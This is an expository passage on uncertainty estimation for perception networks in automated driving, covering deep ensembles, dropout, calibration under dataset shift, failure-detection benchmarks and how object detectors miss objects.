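Averaging over members works well against errors that occur independently. If five networks were each confidently wrong on 2% of pixels, independently of the others, all five would be wrong on the same pixel about three times in a billion. But if half of each network's errors came from a shared cause, all the networks would be wrong together on about 1% of pixels, whether the ensemble had five members or fifty.

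The bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics, makes this exact. Let *f* be the true distance to a surface, *y* a noisy measurement of it, $\hat f$ one network's prediction and $\bar f$ the average prediction over all the training sets and seeds that might have been used. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat f)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar f-f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}$$

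Spread among members can estimate only the variance. It contains no information about the bias, because computing the bias requires the true value *f*.

The wall in the earlier example is 5 metres away. If five depth networks place it at 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 metres, their average is 9.0 metres and their standard deviation is 0.14 metres, which looks like a precise measurement. Their average squared error against the true distance is 16.02 square metres, of which the spread accounts for 0.02 and the shared error for 16. Adding more networks would only improve the estimate of the spread.

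Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend this decomposition to other losses, including those for classification, and conclude that such methods cannot fully estimate epistemic uncertainty. They argue that finite data and regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting noise, bias every trained network in the same direction, even though large networks can in principle represent almost any function.

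They show this with a deep ensemble on artificial data. On one side of the input range, the true curve oscillates rapidly and has almost no noise. Regularisation prevents the members from following the oscillation, and they all fail in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stays low even though the predictions are far off. The aleatoric estimate rises instead, because each network also predicts a variance, which absorbs the systematic error along with the noise.

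A monitor that used total uncertainty might therefore still raise an alarm in this example, because the training data contain the oscillation and the networks could learn how large their errors were. If the training images include no fallen crates, the networks are not trained to predict a higher variance when one appears.

The spread also misses part of the variance, because the members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same training set, and a different one would have produced different networks. Jain and Bates separate the variance due to the training set from the variance due to the random seed by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a data set. In their classification tasks, the seed usually contributed more to the disagreement than the reweighting did, and they offer this as an explanation of why deep ensembles work. Their theory assumes that some setting of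 the network's weights gives the true probabilities, so it excludes the bias that arises when no setting does. Reweighting also cannot add kinds of objects that the data set lacks, such as crates.

Shared data, labels and architecture can each cause all members to make the same error. If snow accompanies wolves in the training images, every member can learn to recognize wolves by the snow, whatever its random seed. If annotators marked flat debris as road, every member learns to label it as road. Disagreement between members is still a useful proxy for error in many cases, since sparse data tend to increase both the members' shared bias and the spread of their predictions. Its usefulness depends on whether the members can reach different answers.

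### How different the members are

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured how much two networks' predictions differ by counting the test images they label differently. Networks trained from different seeds had nearly unrelated weights and made clearly different predictions. Applying dropout masks to a single trained network produced predictions close to the original network's. This gap in diversity widened on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. A mistake learned by one network is therefore likely to remain under most dropout masks, while training from a new seed has some chance of removing it.

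Networks that often disagree can still share errors. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of images and give different labels on 12%, they can give the same wrong label on as many as 4%.

Attempts to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need can entirely remove the differences between their members. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, five members need 1.01 million numbers instead of 5 million. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each method separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

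| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on house numbers | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | – | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble's members made nearly the same predictions even on images of house numbers, and the method performed much like a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights. Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that the method's inventors reported stronger results, and attribute most of the difference to the inventors' larger networks and longer training.

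Architecture alone can have a similar effect on fully separate networks. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which are used for data such as molecules and road maps. Each layer of these networks mixes the information at a point with that of its neighbours. Across eight data sets, independently trained ensemble members made very similar predictions, which the researchers call epistemic collapse. They link this mathematically to the mixing, which smooths out differences between neighbouring points in every member.

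In image classification, ensembles typically assign about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. For the graph classifiers, the gain was below 1%, and doubling the ensemble to ten members changed little. In estimating traffic speeds across a road network, the ensemble's probabilities were worse than those of a baseline that gave every location the same average and spread. These graph networks don't process camera images, so the size of the effect may differ for a segmenter.

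Even in vision, disagreement between ensemble members may add less information than it seems to. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested 13 ensembles on familiar images and on images with a distribution shift. The members disagreed more on the shifted images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, they disagreed nearly as much on the familiar images as on the shifted ones. The increase came from shifted images on which the individual networks were already less certain.

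This suggests that shift does not make confident members more likely to disagree, which is discouraging for a monitor meant to catch confident errors. However, the shifted images showed the same classes as the training set, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar objects such as crates.

An engineer could try to train the ensemble members to make different predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised differences between predictions. Rewarding differences improved ensembles of small networks but harmed those of large ones. Large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions, which the extra term disturbs most.

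The study also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks differ less from one another. The study judged ensembles by the quality of their averaged predictions, so it leaves open whether forcing networks to differ would help a monitor whose output isn't used for driving catch more errors.

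### What ensembles improve

Deep ensembles remain among the strongest general methods. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. When they tested digit classifiers on letters, Monte Carlo dropout classified some letters with very high confidence, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose much more as they added members. According to Fort and colleagues, ensembles also tended to beat approximate Bayesian methods in 2019 benchmarks, particularly under distribution shift, which the next section examines.

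Abe and colleagues (2022) found that one larger network can match an ensemble's gains over a single member. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network scored almost the same, and both tended to improve on the same images. A team with a fixed computing budget may therefore get as much from a bigger network as from an ensemble.

Averaging the members' predictions improves accuracy, which makes the system safer because a corrected error no longer needs to be detected. But averaging mostly corrects mistakes that only a minority of members make, which disagreement between members would have exposed. The remaining errors are more often ones that most or all members share.

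### Dropout uncertainty on wrong outputs

Two studies from 2026 tested whether dropout uncertainty is higher on wrong outputs. One is acoustic and the other medical, so they show what can happen with dropout but provide little evidence of how often it happens in driving.

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026, *SECURE-AI*) ran 20 dropout passes through a trained cough detector on 12,161 recordings. Average entropy was lower on wrong outputs (0.451) than on correct ones (0.571), whereas a useful monitor would show higher entropy on wrong outputs. Keeping only the half with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. The detector often mistook speech for coughing, and it did so under nearly every dropout mask, so most passes produced the same error. Distance from known coughs in the network's feature space separated real from false detections better than entropy did, with an AUROC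 of 0.86.

In the same study, however, keeping the most confident half of predictions raised accuracy by more than 11 percentage points after temperature scaling and a change in the decision threshold. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking when there are two classes, so some of the reversal may come from the original decision threshold rather than from dropout.

*Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans of 126 patients. Dropout entropy appeared excellent by the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.98 for both networks in finding wrongly labelled voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

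One of the networks nevertheless had almost no entropy on the enhancing tumour, a region that matters for treatment. The average there was 0.054, and it was just as low for patients whose tumour was outlined badly as for those whose tumour was outlined well. Most of a scan is easy background, so errors can score as more uncertain than most correct voxels even when the score is useless within one small region. A road scene is similar, with a few pixels of debris among hundreds of thousands of pixels of asphalt and sky.

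The other network's entropy did rise with its errors. The median overlap between predicted and true tumour was 0.835 for the quarter of patients with the highest entropy and 0.925 for the quarter with the lowest. Dropout can therefore give useful warning of errors in one network and none in another, even when their overall AUROC is the same.

### Large robot models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training several is expensive because they are so large, and many were not trained with dropout. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) instead add small random changes to the weights of one trained model. They compare the movements planned by the original and four altered copies, and treat the variance among these movements as epistemic uncertainty.

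In simulated tasks with changed objects, positions or surroundings, this score detected failed attempts with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling several movements from the unaltered model. Results varied widely, and in one set of tasks with moved objects, where the robot failed 79% of the time, the AUROC was only 0.640. On a real arm with an unfamiliar cup, the score reached 0.862, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs reached 0.948. Like the networks produced by dropout, the altered copies stay close to one trained model, so they are likely to share many of its errors.

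Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a single model instead of comparing multiple predictions. Their score measures how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations in that model's features. It ranked tasks by success rate about as well as disagreement between two separately trained models did, and one version needed up to about 50 times less computing time.

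Counting the training demonstrations for each task ranked the tasks at least as well as either method did. A robot would also need to know whether a particular attempt will fail, but within a task, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55 for the two leading disagreement scores and 0.57 to 0.61 for the feature-based ones. These values are low partly because of chance, since the same starting position often led to success on one run and failure on the next.

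## How these estimates hold up when the data change

A network trained mostly on clear daytime images will also have to recognize cars and pedestrians in fog, at dusk and through a dirty lens. The correct labels stay the same, but the network makes more mistakes. Calibration tests check whether confidence falls enough on average to match the lower accuracy, but a monitor depends more on whether confidence falls furthest on the outputs that are wrong.

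### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison that much later work on dataset shift builds on. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They rotated or slid the test digits by increasing amounts, and applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each set. They also tested classifiers of newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA, and a model that predicts clicks on online adverts.

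They compared seven methods. Earlier sections covered four of them: the maximum softmax probability, temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data, Monte Carlo dropout, and a deep ensemble, here with ten members. The fifth was stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The last two apply dropout or variational inference to the final layer only, which takes less computation.

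They measured the Brier score as well as accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). With two classes, a probability of 0.9 on the right class scores 0.02, and 0.9 on the wrong class scores 1.62. The score therefore penalises both inaccuracy and poor calibration, with the largest penalties for confident errors.

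Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the shift in the data grew. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in percent, across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advert clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
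| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

In this benchmark, temperature scaling still improved calibration on corrupted photographs, but the benefit shrank as the corruption grew. On the worst-affected quarter of the CIFAR-10 sets, a gap of at least 18 points remained between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction only on the advert data. Researchers often cite the benchmark as evidence that temperature scaling fails under shift, which is a broader claim than these results support.

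Ensembles degraded least on photographs, but variational inference did best on shifted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, and dropout was better calibrated than ensembles on the advert data. A lower ECE does not always mean better probabilities overall. On ImageNet, dropout more than halved the median ECE compared with softmax alone, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733.

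Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do well only because they have more weights by doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network. Calibration did not improve at medium or high shift. In the work described earlier, Abe and colleagues found that one wider network could match a small ensemble on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and widened them by different amounts, so we can't tell from them how much of an ensemble's benefit a single larger network could provide.

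Methods that did better on average still made many confident errors. Most of the digit classifiers gave high confidence to images of letters. In the DNA test, the researchers trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were right. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all the wrong ones in that group. The percentage depends on how many unfamiliar sequences the mixture contains.

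### Real shifts and pretrained networks

Blur and noise added by software may not have the same effects as the changes that occur in real use. Roschewitz and colleagues, whose comparison of training losses appears in an earlier section, therefore used mostly real changes in the data: tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, mammograms from other scanners, wildlife photographs from new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They also included networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge image collections.

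The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration method the researchers added. After a further test, the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than network size. Ensembles of three networks were again better calibrated than their members, which confirms the older result on more realistic data. The choice of training loss mattered less than it had seemed, since none of the special losses consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy after temperature scaling or a similar correction.

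The study also found a simple way to make temperature scaling more robust for a single network. Engineers enlarge the calibration set by about a tenth with unrelated images, each labeled with equal probability for every class. The fitted temperature must then also suit images on which the network's predictions should favor no class. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, which helped even when the task was reading chest X-rays.

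In the earlier fog example, every clear-weather output had a margin of 4.4 and 95% of them were right, so the best temperature was 1.5. Suppose engineers add one texture image for every ten clear-weather ones, and the network gives the texture images the same margin. The average target for the favoured class drops from 0.95 to 0.91, and the best temperature rises to 1.9. Confidence in the fogged vehicle labelled as road falls from 0.98 to 0.96, but confidence in the clear-weather outputs also falls, to 0.91, although 95% of them are still right. The monitor still has no threshold that catches the error without rejecting all the clear-weather outputs.

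This is the same trade-off between shifted and familiar data that the study found with training losses. Adding texture images often made ensembles worse, however. Their best results under shift came from applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. All these comparisons use ECE and the Brier score, so they do not directly measure how many errors a monitor would catch.

### Detectors on changed images

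In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested whether the uncertainty of a detector's boxes rises as its performance falls. They used three detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and then tested them on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in bad weather, paintings, handmade models, cartoons, sketches and tattoos.

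Their method, Monte Carlo stochastic depth, works like Monte Carlo dropout but randomly skips whole blocks of layers instead of single units. It usually ranked errors somewhat better than dropout on familiar photographs, but its detection performance was slightly worse. The two methods behaved almost identically under shift. The table shows the dropout results. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, combines how many objects they find with how accurate their boxes are. A perfect score is 1.

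| Detector | Measure | COCO | Weather | Painting | Sketch | Tattoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | mAP | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.148 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| | Entropy | 0.796 | 1.101 | 1.289 | 1.310 | 1.569 |
| YOLOv8x | mAP | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.382 | 0.201 | 0.156 |
| | Entropy | 0.0092 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 |
| RT-DETRx | mAP | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.201 | 0.137 |
| | Entropy | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | 0.1000 | 0.1051 | 0.1247 |

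When the images changed from COCO to tattoos, the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell by 76% and its entropy nearly doubled. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, which Müller and colleagues call dense detectors, each lost about 69% of their mAP, but their entropy rose by only 22% and 33%. Smaller shifts were even harder to detect from entropy. In bad weather, the case closest to driving, RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its mAP while its entropy rose by less than 1%. The mAP of YOLOv8x almost halved from paintings to sketches, but its entropy barely changed.

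The comparison between detectors is rough because their entropies are on different scales. Faster R-CNN uses softmax to divide probability among the classes, so the researchers computed one entropy over the whole distribution. The other two detectors score each class separately as present or absent, and the researchers averaged the entropy over all classes. This averaging can hide a change in the few classes that matter, because most classes are clearly absent from any given box and their entropy stays nearly constant.

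Missed objects don't count towards the entropy. If fog hides half the pedestrians and the detector still finds the other half easily, mAP falls sharply while the average entropy of the remaining boxes may not change. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the confidence cut-off they use to filter boxes before measuring anything.

A detector's calibration on familiar photographs did not predict how much its entropy would change when the data changed. With dropout, Faster R-CNN had an expected calibration error of 21% on COCO, far worse than YOLOv8x (6%) or RT-DETRx (9%).

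### Corrupted sensors in 3D detection

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied data shift in the setting closest to automated driving. They used the nuScenes driving data set to train one detector on images from six vehicle cameras and another on lidar. They fitted each calibration method on uncorrupted scenes, then tested it on scenes with simulated snow, fog, motion blur, darkness, missing lidar points and other corruptions.

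Their version of ECE compares the confidence of reported boxes with precision, the share of those boxes that match a real object. The values here are percentages averaged over several confidence cut-offs. Isotonic regression, one of the methods in the table, fits a rising step curve that converts each raw score into an observed precision.

| Calibration method | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
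|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, all classes together | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On corrupted camera images, using a single temperature for all classes was barely better than leaving the scores unadjusted. Fitting a separate curve for each class still did much better, though corruption more than doubled its error.

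The density-aware methods try to lower confidence when an object looks unfamiliar. These detectors represent each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. A second model learns how common different lists are among correct detections in the training data. At run time, it computes how far the density of a new list lies from the usual value, *d*, and the calibrator adjusts the temperature for that one object:

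$$T(d)=T\,\bigl[1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\bigr]$$

The constant *s* is fitted on the calibration data, and γ limits the size of the correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues set γ to 0.2 for classification, so the temperature can change by at most 20%. In the fog example, the largest correction would raise the temperature from 1.5 to 1.8 and lower the confidence in the fogged vehicle from 0.98 to 0.97. Larger values of γ did not improve the camera detector's calibration under corruption.

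This method gives each object its own temperature, so unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can change which outputs rank as least confident. But the average improvement was small compared with the best class-by-class method, and it was uneven. For the camera detector, density-aware isotonic regression cut the error in darkness from 8.4% to 6.5% but raised it in fog from 5.9% to 6.9%. Roschewitz and colleagues had also found mixed effects with an earlier density-aware method for image classification.

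The study also calibrated the predicted variance of each box's position. Density-aware scaling usually improved this calibration, but not when the lidar data were spatially misaligned. Its calibration error for position was then 8.9%, compared with 8.2% for the uncalibrated variances. The density model can still score a car in the wrong place as an ordinary car, which would explain the result.

Ensembles and dropout, which did well on photographs in 2019, performed poorly here even on familiar scenes. A six-member ensemble of camera detectors had a calibration error of 9.1%, slightly worse than the 8.6% of a single uncalibrated detector, and its mAP fell from 38% to 33%. The difficulty came from combining the members' boxes. The algorithm that matched boxes across members merged neighbouring objects in crowded scenes, such as adjacent traffic cones. It also discarded any box that only one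 member produced. Such a box may be a false detection or a real object that the other members missed, so discarding it removes some of the disagreement that a monitor would need.

### Why average uncertainty can rise while the ranking gets worse

Even when uncertainty rises as the data change, a monitor may catch a smaller share of the errors. Average uncertainty depends on all outputs, most of which are usually right, whereas catching errors depends on how uncertain the wrong outputs are compared with the right ones. For example, a segmenter's average uncertainty may rise in fog mostly because it becomes less certain about pixels it still labels correctly. If its uncertainty about mislabeled pixels rises less, a monitor that flags the most uncertain pixels may miss more of the errors.

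| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pixels and their uncertainty | 950 at 0.10 | 700 at 0.40 |
| Wrong pixels and their uncertainty | 50 at 0.50 | 150 at 0.50, 150 at 0.10 |
| Average uncertainty | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of errors caught at a threshold of 0.30 | 100% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate at that threshold | 0% | 100% |

The average uncertainty triples, as one would hope, but the AUROC drops to the level of guessing. Fog raises the segmenter's uncertainty about pixels it still labels correctly, such as the softened edges of a kerb. It also causes a new kind of error, in which a grey vehicle looks just like road and the segmenter labels it as road with as much confidence as it gave to clean asphalt before the fog. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would remove the false alarms but still miss half the errors.

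Two 2026 segmentation studies described earlier found errors with low uncertainty, though neither measured this exact effect. The errors were in badly outlined brain tumours and in birds that Achara and colleagues' networks mislabelled after training on biased backgrounds.

A rise in average uncertainty may still be a useful sign that conditions have changed and a vehicle should slow down, even if it can't show which objects the vehicle has misread. The weather results for RT-DETRx suggest that some detectors would not give even this warning.

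### Rejecting the least confident outputs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence still helps to reject errors when the data change. They used 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise scenes in satellite and aerial images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

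Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covers nearly the whole image. Such an image shows little of the ground, so an ideal classifier would have very low confidence. But almost all of the classifiers were overconfident, and ECE at that level ranged from 32% to 82%, compared with about 4% on clean images.

One of the study's tests rejects the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measures accuracy on the rest. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that this kind of rejection can't avoid confidently wrong predictions. However, rejecting only 10% of images limits how much accuracy can improve, especially under severe shift. A perfect confidence score, which would reject only errors, would raise accuracy from 84% to 93%, but from 15% to only 17%, because most of the errors would remain among the accepted images. A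 small gain therefore does not by itself prove that the confidence ranking has failed. The researchers also computed a measure that covers every rejection rate, which avoids this problem.

Lehmann and colleagues also measured confident errors more directly, by counting wrong predictions that had confidence above 0.9 even though the corruption had moved the image's features further than the median. These made up about 14% of images for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial data and 6% for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption, which may have kept their confidence high while the useful information disappeared. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is a correlation across 15 encoders.

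Temperature scaling and ensembles did not prevent the decline. These ensembles were a weak test of the method because their five members were small classifiers on the same encoder, so none of them had any information that the encoder lost. A Gaussian process classifier, which represents uncertainty over possible functions, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

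The study also shows a risk in choosing a network by its calibration on clean data. The encoders' ranking by calibration error on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at the third level of cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### The 2022 failure-detection benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues tested ranking more broadly. They compared softmax confidence with entropy, several dropout scores, scores that a network learns in order to predict its own errors, and scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The tests covered familiar images, corrupted images, new variants of known classes and entirely new classes.

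The table shows their preferred measure for selected scores, all using convolutional networks. The measure is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds and given in percent, so lower is better. ConfidNet is a learned score that estimates the probability of the true class.

| Confidence score | CIFAR-100, familiar | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Wildlife, familiar sites | Wildlife, new sites | Tissue slides, familiar hospitals | Tissue slides, new hospital |
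|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7.0 | 28.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout passes | 6.7 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 15.1 |
| Dropout disagreement | 7.7 | 28.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 16.4 |
| ConfidNet | 7.3 | 29.0 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 |

Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over dropout passes, was the best or close to the best on familiar data and on every kind of shift except new classes. It did well overall because it was consistent, whereas ConfidNet, for example, did better on tissue slides but had about twice softmax's error rate on wildlife photographs. Disagreement between dropout passes, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, had no special advantage under shift, where that uncertainty should matter most. Scores designed to find unfamiliar inputs did better than softmax on images from entirely different collections.

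With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, averaging over dropout passes slightly lowered the already tiny error rate on slides from familiar hospitals. But on slides from a new hospital, it raised the error rate from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Even the best score in this benchmark was far from good under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, an average of 27% of the accepted outputs were wrong. Part of the increase under shift comes from the network making more mistakes, not from worse ranking. A network that misclassifies half its images would average 15% even if its confidence ranked every error below every correct output.

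Jaeger and colleagues also found a fault in how software usually computes softmax confidence. When the margin is large enough, the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, so these predictions all tie. For the vision transformer on familiar CIFAR-10 images, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded 82% of predictions this way and reduced the AUROC for finding errors from 0.949 to 0.859. With 16-bit numbers, which take less memory, the AUROC fell to 0.693. Engineers can avoid this by using 64-bit numbers or by dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax, so temperature scaling can improve the ranking here after all.

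The benchmark did not include deep ensembles, which performed best on corrupted photographs in 2019. Its result therefore shows that softmax confidence is hard to beat with a single network, but it does not measure how much better an ensemble would rank the same errors.

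## Objects the detector never reports

When the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no detection whose uncertainty can be scored. To catch the miss, a monitor needs other evidence, such as the detector's internal features or earlier frames.

### How a detector loses an object

Many detectors start with a large number of candidate boxes and discard nearly all of them. They can lose a real object at any of four stages:

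1. Choose candidates. RetinaNet, a widely used camera detector, starts from a dense grid of 163,206 boxes for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. Faster R-CNN first scores its grid boxes by how likely they are to contain any object at all, then keeps about 1,000.
2. Adjust and classify. The network shifts the edges of each candidate to fit the object and scores it for every class, including a background class for everything the detector should ignore.
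3. Apply the cut-off. The detector discards a candidate if none of its object classes scores high enough.
4. Remove overlapping boxes. Several candidates usually cover the same object, so within each class the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any that overlap it too much. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together, and the usual limit is 0.5.

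The detector's last stage can delete a correct box. Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and the box for the one behind scores 0.7 while the box for the one in front scores 0.9. If the boxes overlap by 0.55, the software deletes the lower-scoring box, and the detector never reports the pedestrian behind.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) looked for the stage at which Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet lost each object they missed. With a cut-off of 0.3, the detectors missed 29% and 33% of the labelled objects in COCO, respectively.

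| Why the detector missed the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate fitted it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved the box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| No object class reached the cut-off | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Only a wrong class reached the cut-off | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| The software deleted the correct box as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Miller and colleagues call the third cause background classification. It accounted for 83% and 95% of misses on images from robots that searched underground tunnels for objects such as backpacks and survivors. When a person rotated objects in front of a humanoid robot, the detector instead missed them most often because it confused them with another class. Results on everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence of why a detector will miss objects on a particular robot.

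### No box, no score

Some misses leave a box that a monitor could check, because the detector gave the object the wrong class or misplaced the box. But Miller and colleagues found no such box for 47% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO and 52% of RetinaNet's. Monte Carlo dropout helps with these misses only if the detector reports the object in at least one pass.

The detector usually computes scores for a pedestrian it misses, perhaps 0.9 for background and 0.06 for pedestrian, and then discards the candidate. A monitor could examine discarded candidates, but nearly all of them are background. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of RetinaNet's candidates would raise about 163 false alarms per image.

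*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) proposes a model that gives any chosen region of the image a calibrated probability of being occupied, whether or not a box lies there. Engineers could then query the lane ahead directly. But calibration doesn't guarantee that regions with missed objects get higher probabilities than empty ones.

### Lowering the cut-off

Lowering a detector's confidence cut-off can recover some missed objects, but it also adds false detections. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) lowered the cut-off of a YOLOv8 detector from 0.25 to 0.01 on 1,484 driving images. Correct boxes rose from 3,349 to 4,818, and false ones from 938 to 1,864. Of the added boxes, 39% were false, compared with 22% of the original ones. In one night-time scene, the detector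 missed a pedestrian and a car at a cut-off of 0.1. At 0.05 it found both, but it also reported several objects that did not exist.

Sahu and colleagues then filtered the extra boxes by changing the colours of each detected object several times, rerunning the detector each time, and deleting boxes whose score or position varied too much. With the cut-off at 0.01, this left 4,156 correct boxes and 908 false ones. The unfiltered detector at 0.25 gave fewer correct boxes and more false ones. They tuned the filter on the test images, so it may do less well on new ones. It also ran at only five frames a second.

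A lower cut-off also does not recover objects lost at other stages. In the COCO results, about 30% of Faster R-CNN's misses occurred because the detector either produced no well-fitting box or discarded it as a duplicate. Lowering the cut-off helps even less in bad weather. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, tested a traffic-sign detector with a cut-off of 0.5. It missed 25% of signs in ordinary images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. The detector would have had to accept every candidate to bring the rain and fog figures back to about 25%.

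### Fourteen missed frames

A single missed frame rarely matters, because a tracker links detections over time and predicts where each object should be when the detector briefly loses it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how many misses would cause a crash with a stopped car. Their lidar detector runs at 10 frames a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then interrupt the braking long enough to cause a crash.

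In the worst case they found, the vehicle approaches at 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h) and starts to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car. At 19.65 metres, when the vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second, the tracker loses the car and the vehicle accelerates. After 0.48 seconds it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop under its hardest braking. If the tracker loses the car for any longer, the vehicle hits it. The vehicle can brake at only 2.86 metres per second squared, far less than an ordinary car on dry asphalt, so the count of 14 frames doesn't apply to vehicles in general.

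The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of uncrowded test frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and assumed that misses were independent. The chance of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the approach is then about 1 in 87,000.

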